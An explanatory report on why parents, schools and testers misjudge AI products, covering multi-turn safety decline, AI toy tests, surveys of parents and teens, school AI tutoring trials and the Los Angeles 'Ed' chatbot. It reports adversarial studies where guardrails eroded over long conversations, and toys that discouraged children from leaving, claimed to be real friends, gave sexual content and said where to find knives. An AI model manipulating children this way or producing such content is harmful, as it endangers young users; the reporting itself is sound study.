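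The biographies were somewhat exaggerated, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But some chatbots now store facts about a user from one conversation to the next, which gradually builds up a biography. A school official who tests an AI tutor in fluent English sees how it treats a fluent speaker, but it may treat a pupil who arrived in the country last year differently.

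It is less clear whether current models still do this. Two tests of 2026 systems got different results, and neither varied education or fluency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 960 variations of medical cases and found no significant effect of the patient's race or sex, though the results didn't rule out clinically important differences. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three cheaper models of the kind that symptom checkers are likely to run on, and reports that they rated the urgency of the same symptoms differently by gender. It used a single set of symptoms (headache, blurred vision, nausea), so it can't show how general the problem is.

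Better models have helped people who write in less common languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) found that accuracy on a sample of 100 Nepali questions about sexual and reproductive health rose from 26% with GPT-3.5 to only 50% with GPT-4. Both models are now old.

### Long conversations with nobody watching

A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far. At the start, the conversation contains little more than the vendor's instructions and a greeting. An hour later, it also includes everything the user has asked for and everything the chatbot has gone along with. If one reply was slightly unsuitable, the next builds on it, and a request the chatbot would have refused at the start can look like a small step from what came before.

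Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured such a decline in three open models. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, but only 15% to 44% of replies were safe after about fifty exchanges. Their simulated user pressed for something harmful throughout, so the figures don't apply to a child chatting about whales, though the pattern of decline may. Safety kept falling even in stretches where the user's messages became milder, which suggests that the accumulated conversation contributed to the decline. The researchers note, however, that the milder messages may still have pursued the same aim indirectly.

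The separate filters that vendors often put around the model can also miss this decline. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), most of these filters check each message and its reply in isolation, so they overlook harm that builds up over several turns that each look harmless.

Chatbots also get worse over the course of ordinary conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, on follow-up questions that real patients had asked doctors online. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn, and after one wrong answer another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely. This may be partly because follow-up questions are harder and some patients' problems are difficult throughout. Still, a short trial covers only the early turns, when a chatbot tends to perform best. This fits what testers saw in the toys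 whose filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

A demonstration also has someone in charge of it. In a 2026 clinic study, Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for the preset safety reasons, but corrected or added to up to six. This is reassuring about a chatbot supervised by a physician, but much weaker evidence about one that a patient uses alone. Someone demonstrating a product to a care home or a school does a little of the physicians' work without noticing, by rephrasing a question that got a poor answer or starting a new chat when the replies become odd.

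The people around the user can also influence the answer. In the test of ChatGPT Health, some cases included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this changed the advice markedly (an odds ratio of 11.7, with a wide margin of error), mostly towards less urgent care. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). That may be true of the written cases, but it is not unusual for a husband to dismiss symptoms as indigestion.

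### Who notices a wrong answer?

An error does less harm when somebody catches it. A parent who hears from a toy that whales lay eggs will laugh it off, while a four-year-old may believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gives a wrong answer one time in ten. A tester who catches nine in ten of those errors is misled by one answer in a hundred, while a user who catches two in ten is misled by eight. The AI performed identically for both, so this difference is part of the outcome gap. The tester is likely to underestimate it because the errors seemed obvious.

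The medical trial suggests that people are poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. They would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant justified their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

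Better answers may even be harder to use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. This is weak evidence, since the study included only ten laypeople and five physicians. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, also cites a test of an older ChatGPT in which laypeople and experts agreed only 34% of the time about which answers were right.

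Expertise does not fully protect people from relying on AI when they shouldn't. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and answered again. As the title indicates, their accuracy rose, but some of their reliance was misplaced. The proxy deployer may also be less expert than the user. For example, a nurse will catch errors in a charting assistant that the manager who bought it would miss. The product is then riskier in the manager's trial than in the nurse's use, but the manager doesn't see the risk because the errors go unnoticed.

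### Which gaps are closing?

The gap from missing information has probably narrowed most, because an AI can ask for what it lacks and a vendor can make it do so with a few lines of instructions. The gap in speech recognition has probably narrowed second most. On the recordings of Arabic-speaking children, a newer version of Whisper cut the error rate from 82% to 66%. But in the study of autistic children, a larger recogniser made fewer mistakes with both children and adults, so a product can improve and still recognise children less accurately than adults. That difference would matter little if errors became rare enough, but 66% is far above that level.

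Guardrails still weaken over long conversations, and this problem has shrunk less, at least in the open models that researchers tested in 2026. Vendors are largely the ones who can fix it, by applying filters to the whole conversation or limiting its length. We don't know how much unequal treatment based on users' education or fluency has shrunk, because the evidence for it comes from models of 2024.

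How people use a correct answer depends most on the user and has probably changed least. In the medical trial, about half of the loss came after the model had named the right condition, and a more knowledgeable model would not by itself recover that half. Better models do make fewer errors for users to miss. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' respiratory questions among three models, though all three underestimated the urgency of some urgent cases. But users who could not spot an older model's mistakes probably won't find a newer model's rarer mistakes any easier to spot.

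## What do parents misjudge when they choose AI for a child?

A parent who chooses an AI for a child needs some idea of how the child will use it. Surveys suggest that many parents lack this, even when the child is a teenager who could tell them. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in autumn 2025. In the survey, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents thought their teenager did.

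Only 18% of parents said their teenager did not use chatbots, and about three in ten were unsure. The unsure parents are more than enough to account for the 13-point gap, so it doesn't mean that 13% of parents believed something false. About four in ten had never talked with their teenager about chatbots.

The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include Google, TikTok and Roblox, found a similar gap in spring 2026. It surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia. According to FOSI (2026), 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. Parents also underestimated how much their children did online for school, which parents tend to approve of, so children hiding their activity can't fully explain the gap. FOSI did not weight the answers to match the population,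 so the gap is more informative than the exact percentages.

Parents overestimate some of the ways children use AI and underestimate others. The Lisbon Council's *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use* (2026) charts the results of a Common Sense Media survey of 557 people in the European Union about AI use among 12- to 17-year-olds.

| Use of AI | Young people who report it | Parents who believe it | Parents' error (points) |
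|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 56% | 39% | −17 |
| Help with schoolwork | 48% | 59% | +11 |
| Making images or videos | 27% | 47% | +20 |
| Companionship | 5% | 20% | +15 |

Parents underestimated the most ordinary use and overestimated the ones that make the news. Some of the difference may arise because young people are embarrassed to admit that they talk to a chatbot for company. American teenagers reported more of this, though they were asked different questions. In the main report on the Pew survey, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only 18% of the parents would be comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot for emotional support, but the published totals don't show whether those were the parents of the teenagers who did.

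A parent may forbid a chatbot for fear that it will become the child's best friend, when the child mostly uses it to look things up. Another parent may approve it for homework and never learn that the child also confides in it. But teenagers often find chatbots themselves, and their parents only permit or forbid the use. Parents usually choose a talking toy themselves, and the child may be too young to tell them what happened with it.

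### What parents want from a talking toy

Most parents are wary of these toys. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cites its own nationally representative poll, in which 74% of parents were concerned that an AI toy might say something inappropriate and 83% were concerned about data collection. In the FOSI survey, only 27% thought technology companies were effective at protecting children from harmful content.

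Parents may misjudge the kind of product they are buying. In the same poll, 70% said it was extremely or very important that an AI toy help their child learn. Only 22% wanted a companion, and 56% said they did not. Yet the toys that Common Sense Media tested remembered earlier conversations, used the child's name and expressed affection. When a tester worried about overuse, one of the toys, Bondu, insisted "I'm real as your friend". Bondu also sent several messages to restart the conversation when a tester with an account for a six-year-old ignored it.

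The poll covered parents in general, and those who buy a toy may be keener on companionship than the rest. But a parent who buys one for learning is likely to judge a five-minute trial by whether the toy explains whales well, and such a short trial gives little sign of how attached a child will be after two months.

### What the testers found

The US PIRG Education Fund has tested toys for 40 years, but its annual report first included toys with AI chatbots in 2025. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, the researchers tested four such toys for children aged 3 to 12: Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket; FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear; the Miko 3 robot; and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI. The researchers raised subjects such as sex and dangerous objects, and also told the toys, "I have to leave." Two toys at times discouraged them from leaving, according to the passage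 of the report that FlowingData quotes. One toy talked about sex at length and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned.

In 2026, PIRG tested seven toys. The Miko 3 results below come from Giella (2026), *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, and the rest come from Daily Voice.

| Toy | Earlier tests | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear (FoloToy) | Talked at length about sex and said where to find knives and matches | Cut off unsuitable conversations, even in longer chats |
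| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Gave sexually explicit answers | Did so again, and said where to find bleach, knives and plastic bags |
| Miko 3 robot (Miko) | Protested when testers ended conversations | Protested less often |
| AI Panda (GoLabs) | Not among the four toys of 2025 | Gave sexually explicit answers, ten places to look for knives and steps for lighting a match |

PIRG tested the Alilo bunny about a month after the four toys of November 2025, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Alilo then promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG concluded a year later that any changes the company had made were not enough. FoloToy, by contrast, suspended sales of its AI toys for a time, and its bear later did well under the same kind of questioning.

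A parent who relied on the 2025 results a year later would therefore have trusted Kumma too little, while one who took Alilo's promise as proof of a repair would have trusted its bunny too much. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may have changed by February. The company can update the software after the sale, which could make the bear better or worse.

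Some of the faults were outside the conversation. The Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in Minor Mode, which Ropet says prevents new photos. A parent who read about this mode and switched it on, as the company asked, would still have been wrong to believe that it prevented new photos.

Common Sense Media published its assessment in January 2026, between PIRG's two rounds. Its researchers tested three toys (Grem, Bondu and Miko 3) with prepared questions and free play, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, for reasons including risky advice, drugs, self-harm and unsafe role-play. In one exchange, a tester posing as an eight-year-old mentioned jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Miko 3 suggested "a tree, a bench, your roof, or a window" and added a reminder to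 be safe. Many eight-year-olds could ask that question without trying to provoke the toy.

Other failures were harmless but odd. Miko 3 mistook a tester's remark about sitting down next to it for the name of a song. Bondu confidently said that iron was the most common element in the Milky Way with a two-digit atomic number, when it is neon. If parents react to toys as they did to the parenting chatbot Dewey, they will lose more trust in a toy over the song mistake than over the wrong fact about iron, although only the wrong fact might stay with the child.

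### How often would this happen in ordinary play?

Most of these tests were adversarial, meaning that the testers deliberately looked for failures. They show what a toy can do, but not how often a child will meet it. If we leave aside bad answers to harmless questions, the frequency in ordinary play is a product of two numbers:

chance that an exchange goes wrong = chance that a risky subject comes up × chance that the toy then handles it badly

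An adversarial test estimates how often a toy mishandles risky subjects, but not how often a child raises them. Suppose a child raises one in every 200 exchanges and the toy handles half of those badly, so that one exchange in 400 goes wrong. A parent who tries ten exchanges will almost certainly see no bad answers, while a child who has fifty exchanges a day will get one about every eight days. The toy would look dreadful in the adversarial test and fine in the parent's trial, and both results would accurately reflect what happened.

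Common Sense Media found that 27% of AI toys' answers in its tests were unsuitable, while only 4% of parents in its poll whose children use AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate. It concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of parents. If 27% of answers were unsuitable in ordinary play too, and each answer were independent of the others, about 96% of children would hear at least one unsuitable answer within ten answers. Either ordinary play is much milder than the tests, or nearly all parents are missing or excusing what the toys say.

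Both are probably partly true. The test included prepared questions on sensitive subjects, which would raise the share of bad answers. The raters also applied a professional standard, and a parent might not mind some of the answers they marked down. On the other hand, among parents whose children use AI toys, 33% were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate. Like the parent in the kitchen, they hear only part of the conversation. Transcripts and alerts in the toys' apps helped less than they could have, because the alerts were late or missing in some of the tests.

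The tests can also miss harm. The testers used accounts with children's ages, but they asked what researchers thought a child might ask. A four-year-old may ask something stranger, mispronounce words, and believe the reply. A researcher who tests a toy for a few days also has little chance to grow attached to it, as a child might.

Adversarial tests are better at comparing toys than at estimating harm. In 2026, testers put similar pressure on Kumma and the Alilo bunny, and only the bunny failed. That is a good reason to prefer Kumma, even though nobody knows how often either toy would fail at home with a given child.

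### What could a parent have seen before buying?

An attentive parent shopping online for an AI toy could have spotted a problem from the age label alone. The coalition of child safety groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Daily Voice reports that many listings promoted the toys for children as young as 3 while their age settings were 16 to 18. Common Sense Media found a similar mismatch in cuddly toys that were labeled 13+ but had children aged 3 to 8 in their advertisements.

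The base model's terms could have been another warning. According to Daily Voice, the coalition found a plush bunny marketed for children aged 3 and up that could connect to ChatGPT, which has a minimum age of 13. A parent could discover this conflict by reading documents from both companies, if the listing named the model. The toy may still be safe, since a vendor can add guardrails for children. But the parent is relying on whatever guardrails the vendor has added, because the company behind the base model doesn't offer its own chatbot to children that young.

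Even the company that makes a model may not always know which products use it. After PIRG tested the Alilo bunny, OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain. It was investigating whether the toy used its models at all. PIRG looked into the wider problem in a March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.* Its researchers found more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT, according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. They also built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and say that the major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card.

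Before paying, a parent could not tell how well the filters would work in a long conversation, whether a privacy mode worked, or how the toy would respond to their child's voice. Price was not much of a guide, as Kumma cost $99 when it failed and the GoLabs panda cost $120. Published tests were the best evidence, but PIRG tested seven toys, a small fraction of those on sale.

After the purchase, a parent could have learned more by asking the toy where the knives are, or by talking to it for an hour, but few would think to test a present this way. In the first section's equation, most of these parents' error is probably a user gap. They may have judged their own few minutes with the toy quite well.

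### How makers and shops responded

Miko told Giella that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks, that PIRG had named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails, and that it holds a kidSAFE+ COPPA certification. COPPA is the American law on children's online privacy, so compliance is little evidence that the robot won't recommend jumping off a roof. Outperforming general-purpose models is also a modest claim for a product meant for children aged 5 to 10, because those models are built mainly for adults.

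Amazon first responded to the coalition by saying that it required third-party sellers to comply with the law. Within about ten days it had removed most AI chatbot toys for children. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that these included dozens of toys that PIRG or NBC News had identified. NBC had easily got one of them, a plush cat from Contixo, to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. Walmart and Macy's also withdrew toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). Walmart says it blocks AI toys for children that do not meet its certification requirements. eBay said it continually reviews its policies, but by early December it had not done the same as Amazon.

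Amazon now requires brands to get approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements before selling AI toys. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, said it was unclear how the approval would work and asked Amazon to make the process transparent. Amazon removed products from both Miko and Alilo, although the two companies' toys had done very differently in PIRG's tests. Parents therefore can't use Amazon's listings to judge whether a toy passed or failed a test.

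### Do the toys do children any good?

Parents could also trust these toys too little, but only if the toys can benefit children. The most direct evidence on this comes from Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre's team at the University of Cambridge, which spent a year observing children under five with AI toys. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes it as the first systematic study of how such toys influence development at that age. The researchers concluded that the toys could support language and communication. They also saw the toys misunderstand children, do poorly at pretend play and respond inappropriately to children's emotions.

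Those observations avoid the main weakness of the PIRG and Common Sense Media tests because real children talked to the toys. But saying that the toys "could support" language is a much weaker claim than a measured gain in vocabulary, which would require a comparison with children who played with something else. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the toys can encourage questions, personalize stories and handle simple requests such as telling a joke, but it found no evidence that they teach better than ordinary toys or time with a parent.

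The evidence that parents trust AI too little as a way to help a child learn is still weak. AI may help, but the benefit hasn't been measured, and a picture book offers some of the same benefit without a microphone. The balance may differ for a child who has few people to talk to, or whose parents are learning the local language themselves, but these studies don't show whether it does.

### Bans on sale

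Two American states have decided not to leave the choice to parents for now. California's governor approved Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offering one to retailers. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. A companion chatbot is an AI that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Voice-controlled speakers are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

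Giella gives the ban's starting date as 1 January 2027. The bill doesn't include a starting date, but California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. The ban expires on 1 January 2031. Amazon has said it will not sell the toys in California once the law applies, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under on 24 November 2026, and it takes effect on 22 February 2027. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) reports that each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day. Hochul justified the ban by saying that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas", according to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026).

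The libertarian Reason Foundation opposed an earlier version of the California bill. It argued in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that the definition of a toy could include tutoring tools and learning platforms, and that a temporary ban only postpones the question of regulation. Lawmakers partly addressed the first objection by narrowing the definition. The earlier text covered any product for play by children under 18, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, while the final law covers only physical products for those under 16. Tutoring apps and companion apps on a tablet should therefore fall outside the law, although a companion app may worry a parent more than the bear did.

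The second objection is harder to answer. A ban protects children from toys their parents would have trusted too much, but it also removes good toys, and by itself it produces no evidence about which toys are good. That evidence would have to come from studies like the one in Cambridge while the toys are off the market. California has until 2031 to decide what requirements a toy must meet before it can be sold again.

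Neither law takes away the toys families already own, and both take effect after the 2026 Christmas season. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn parents who had already bought one of these toys and offer them refunds.

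## What do schools misjudge when they buy AI for pupils and teachers?

A school district can vet an AI product more thoroughly than a parent in a toy shop can. It employs lawyers and technical staff, can refuse to sign until a vendor answers its questions, and can try a product in one class before buying it for every class. It also tests its pupils regularly, so it could check whether they learned more with the product. But most districts' formal checks concern data and security, and much of what districts know about how a product teaches comes from the company selling it.

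### Who decides, and what do they look at?

*Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) reports that in the United States, companies market AI products to districts, and administrators select and approve the ones teachers will use. The administrator who chooses an AI tutor won't teach with it or learn from it. Several educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) felt left out of such decisions, and one complained that apps pupils enjoyed had been removed because nobody had vetted them.

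According to *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026), a vendor usually gets approval by signing a data-processing agreement, filling in a security questionnaire and passing legal, privacy and security reviews. In Allentown, Pennsylvania, vendors must also agree that chat logs belong to the district and that they won't train models on pupils' data. These conditions are sensible, but they concern trust in the vendor, and an AI tutor could meet all of them without teaching pupils anything.

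Buyers often have to judge how well a product teaches from demonstrations, recommendations and figures from the vendor. *Signals of Quality in AI-Powered Ed Tech Tools* (2026), from the education nonprofit Bellwether, explains that proper studies are often unavailable, so vendors offer logins, time on task and Net Promoter Scores, which measure how willing people are to recommend a product. None of these measures learning. For example, login counts include pupils who have a chatbot do their homework every evening.

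Bellwether points out that it is hard to tell from a demonstration whether a tool leaves pupils enough of the difficult thinking to do themselves. An AI that immediately gives a full, clear solution will probably impress administrators more than one that asks the pupil to try again.

People in other districts who recommend a tool may have seen the same figures, and they teach different pupils. A researcher told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who noticed during a trial that an AI tool was misreading English learners or penalising them unfairly. A district with few English learners could miss that problem and recommend the tool in good faith.

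Educators' own tests can miss a lot too. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that college educators who built chatbots did not test for 74% of their users' adversarial use.

### What does the vendors' evidence cover?

For its report *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), EdReports, which reviews teaching materials, looked at what ten American providers had published about their AI products. It chose four large publishers, three mid-sized ones and three digital-first companies. Nearly all of them told buyers that educators trusted, loved or used their products, but EdReports could almost never determine how anyone had measured that trust.

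Providers often cited research on an older product. Suppose a 2019 study found that a mathematics programme raised scores, and the publisher added a chatbot in 2025. Even an excellent 2019 study can't show whether the chatbot helps, and the chatbot may do for pupils some of the practice that raised the scores. EdReports found cases where a company displayed the older product's results on the page selling the AI version.

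Only one of the ten companies cited third-party evidence on student outcomes for the AI tool itself. Two named an independent evaluator of their AI feature, and one of those evaluations was about bias and transparency. These counts cover only public material, so some companies may have shown buyers better evidence in private.

Buyers cannot easily solve this problem by comparing products. EdReports found no standard comparison of the instructional quality of AI features. Common Sense Media had rated more than 2,800 educational products for their learning potential, but it paused those reviews in January 2026 to focus on the risks of AI products. A district can therefore find out more easily whether an AI tutor is safe than whether it helps pupils learn.

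### Why do satisfied pupils not prove much?

Independent research is growing fast. Stanford University's SCALE initiative had 1,686 papers on AI in schools in its repository at the end of June 2026. In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 with strong causal evidence, meaning randomised trials or careful comparisons of similar groups. The initiative's earlier review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), had found 20, none of them about pupils using AI in American schools. The update added five studies on that subject.

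Its most useful lesson for buyers is that students who use AI often report a better experience without learning more. The table shows four of the studies that Walker and colleagues summarise.

| Who took part | AI compared with | What they thought of the AI | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 344 pupils aged 14–15, England | Taking notes | Preferred it and found it more helpful | Less than with notes |
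| 50 student teachers, Germany | Excel | Enjoyed it more and thought it more effective | No significant difference |
| 124 people with a biology major | Searching a textbook | Easier and more engaging | No more, even when the AI used pictures |
| 58 high school pupils, United States | A digital textbook | A more positive experience | More, both at once and some days later |

A satisfaction survey would have favoured the AI in all four studies, but only the American pupils in the last one learned more. The studies are mostly small and short, and two did not involve schoolchildren. Still, the English trial did, and it is one of the larger ones. Its chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, though a newer model might well be even more pleasant to use.

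This is the outcome gap in education. Schools could detect it by testing pupils without the AI, but not by looking at how happy the class is or how accurate the AI is.

### When the AI helped, and when it didn't

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which about 1,000 high school pupils in Türkiye practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version called GPT Tutor that drew on guidance from teachers and withheld answers, and others had no AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot got better marks during practice than pupils without AI, but did 17% worse once they had to work alone. Pupils with GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

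Pupils with the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as their classmates, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better than the others, but their exam scores only matched those of pupils who had no AI. Both groups overestimated how much the AI had helped them, so a school that relied on their opinions would have overestimated it too.

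In a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The pupils worked in pairs towards objectives their teacher had set, and the class then discussed the work. Walker and colleagues report that mathematics scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more.

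Google's own team co-authored the trial. It tested the AI together with pair work, objectives and discussion, so a district that buys licences and leaves each pupil alone with the chatbot would get only part of what worked.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on a British trial with 165 pupils. Pupils tutored by an AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. But expert tutors supervised the AI and could revise every message before a pupil saw it, so the trial provides little evidence of how well an AI tutor works without them.

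Pupils may also barely use what the district has bought. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy, for two years in a Tennessee district. Of the pupils who had it, 96% tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The gains were similar to those from practising on Khan Academy without AI. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called the tutor's release a "non-event" for students, according to LA School Report.

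A vendor could truthfully put the 96% in a sales presentation, but a buyer would learn more from the 17%, because a tutor should be most useful just after a mistake.

Even regular use may help only under the right conditions. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial in the same district, in which some of more than 6,000 middle school pupils got an AI tutor on a practice platform. The tutor slowed them down and did not improve their learning overall, as measured by a test a week later. Results were most encouraging for pupils who also had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, but their gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised.

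A tutor advertised as one that "gives hints, not answers" is not guaranteed to help pupils learn. Walker and colleagues also describe a trial in which 199 American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from hints, although they found the hints more encouraging. Those students were older than school pupils and had no homework to get out of, which may explain why answers worked better for them.

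### When the teacher uses the AI

Districts also buy AI for teachers, and it affects pupils even if they never use it. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, describes a ten-week trial in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils at a chain of private schools in Türkiye. The chain gave randomly chosen teachers a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could help with planning, assessment, feedback and administration, while the other teachers worked as usual.

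Among pupils whose teachers had the chatbot, motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and pupils found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Nobody had told them that their teachers were using it. Average exam scores didn't change. But among pupils of the lower-performing teachers (those whose pupils had below-median marks before the trial), scores fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183, according to Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*. That drop in scores would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 45th percentile.

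Kirschner reports that about two-thirds of the teachers' conversations with the chatbot were requests for materials such as lecture notes and homework. The median conversation contained just two prompts. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the chatbot's output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. This is plausible, but FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* makes clear that the researchers neither watched lessons nor studied the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI, so the trial measured the effect of providing this tool, not of AI in general.

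Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf but doesn't bear the full consequences. Here, the teacher saves an hour while the pupil gets a duller lesson. Although teachers see their classes every day, on average they did not change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning. Those who had used AI heavily before the trial became more pessimistic, while those who had used it little became more optimistic. If teachers are no wiser on average after a semester of use, an administrator who asks them whether the tool works can't expect a reliable answer.

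Two other trials in the SCALE review could easily persuade a district to buy such a chatbot. In England, science teachers given ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent about 25 fewer minutes a week preparing lessons, a 31% reduction, and the researchers found no drop in the quality of the lesson plans. In the United States, a tool called Tutor CoPilot suggested to human tutors what to say next. Their pupils' rate of topic mastery was between 4 and 14 percentage points higher, and pupils of the lower-rated and less experienced tutors gained most.

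The results for pupils in Türkiye did not match two conclusions a buyer might draw from these findings, that AI saves time without drawbacks and that it helps weak teachers most. English researchers had rated lesson plans rather than measuring what pupils learned. Tutor CoPilot gave expert-like advice during a session, whereas the Turkish chatbot mostly produced materials beforehand. A buyer who assumes that all AI for teachers is equally good will misjudge at least one of these tools.

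### The Los Angeles chatbot

In March 2024, Los Angeles schools superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched a chatbot called Ed in the country's second-largest district. Ed was meant to answer pupils' and parents' questions in several languages and help improve attendance and academic results. "We know it will succeed," Carvalho told the audience, according to The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*.

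The district had committed $6 million to AllHere, the Boston startup that built Ed. On 14 June 2024 AllHere furloughed most of its employees, and the district shelved the chatbot that month. The district had spent about $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud*. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September.

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026. The search was related to the AllHere contract, according to Los Angeles Times sources cited in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens,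 Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026). Carvalho, who denied wrongdoing, resigned on 21 June 2026. He faced no criminal charges when the article appeared two days later.

The launch, the payments and the collapse are established facts, but the fraud is an allegation. Prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020 when it had earned about $11,000, and that she named the New York and Atlanta school systems as customers when they were not. The charges are about what she told investors, not what Ed could do. Separately, a company whistleblower raised concerns about how AllHere handled pupils' data.

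The district might not have been able to detect the alleged fraud. If the allegations are true, AllHere's founder misled investors for years, and investors usually see more of a company's accounts than customers do. A phone call to New York would have exposed the false customer list, but published reports don't show that Los Angeles ever received that list. Even without detecting fraud, the district could have asked how Ed would keep running if a small startup ran out of money. Bellwether recommends asking vendors about their finances before signing, and gives AllHere as its example.

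It is much less clear whether Los Angeles also misjudged the AI. A district spokesperson refused to tell The Markup how Ed had performed or how many people had used it. Months after the shutdown, the Los Angeles Times had trouble finding pupils, teachers or other staff who had used any part of the system since the launch. Carvalho claimed to know something that no published result supported, but without performance figures, nobody outside the district can work out how far his belief was from the truth. Even if Ed had answered every question perfectly, the district might still have lost it in June because its maker was failing.

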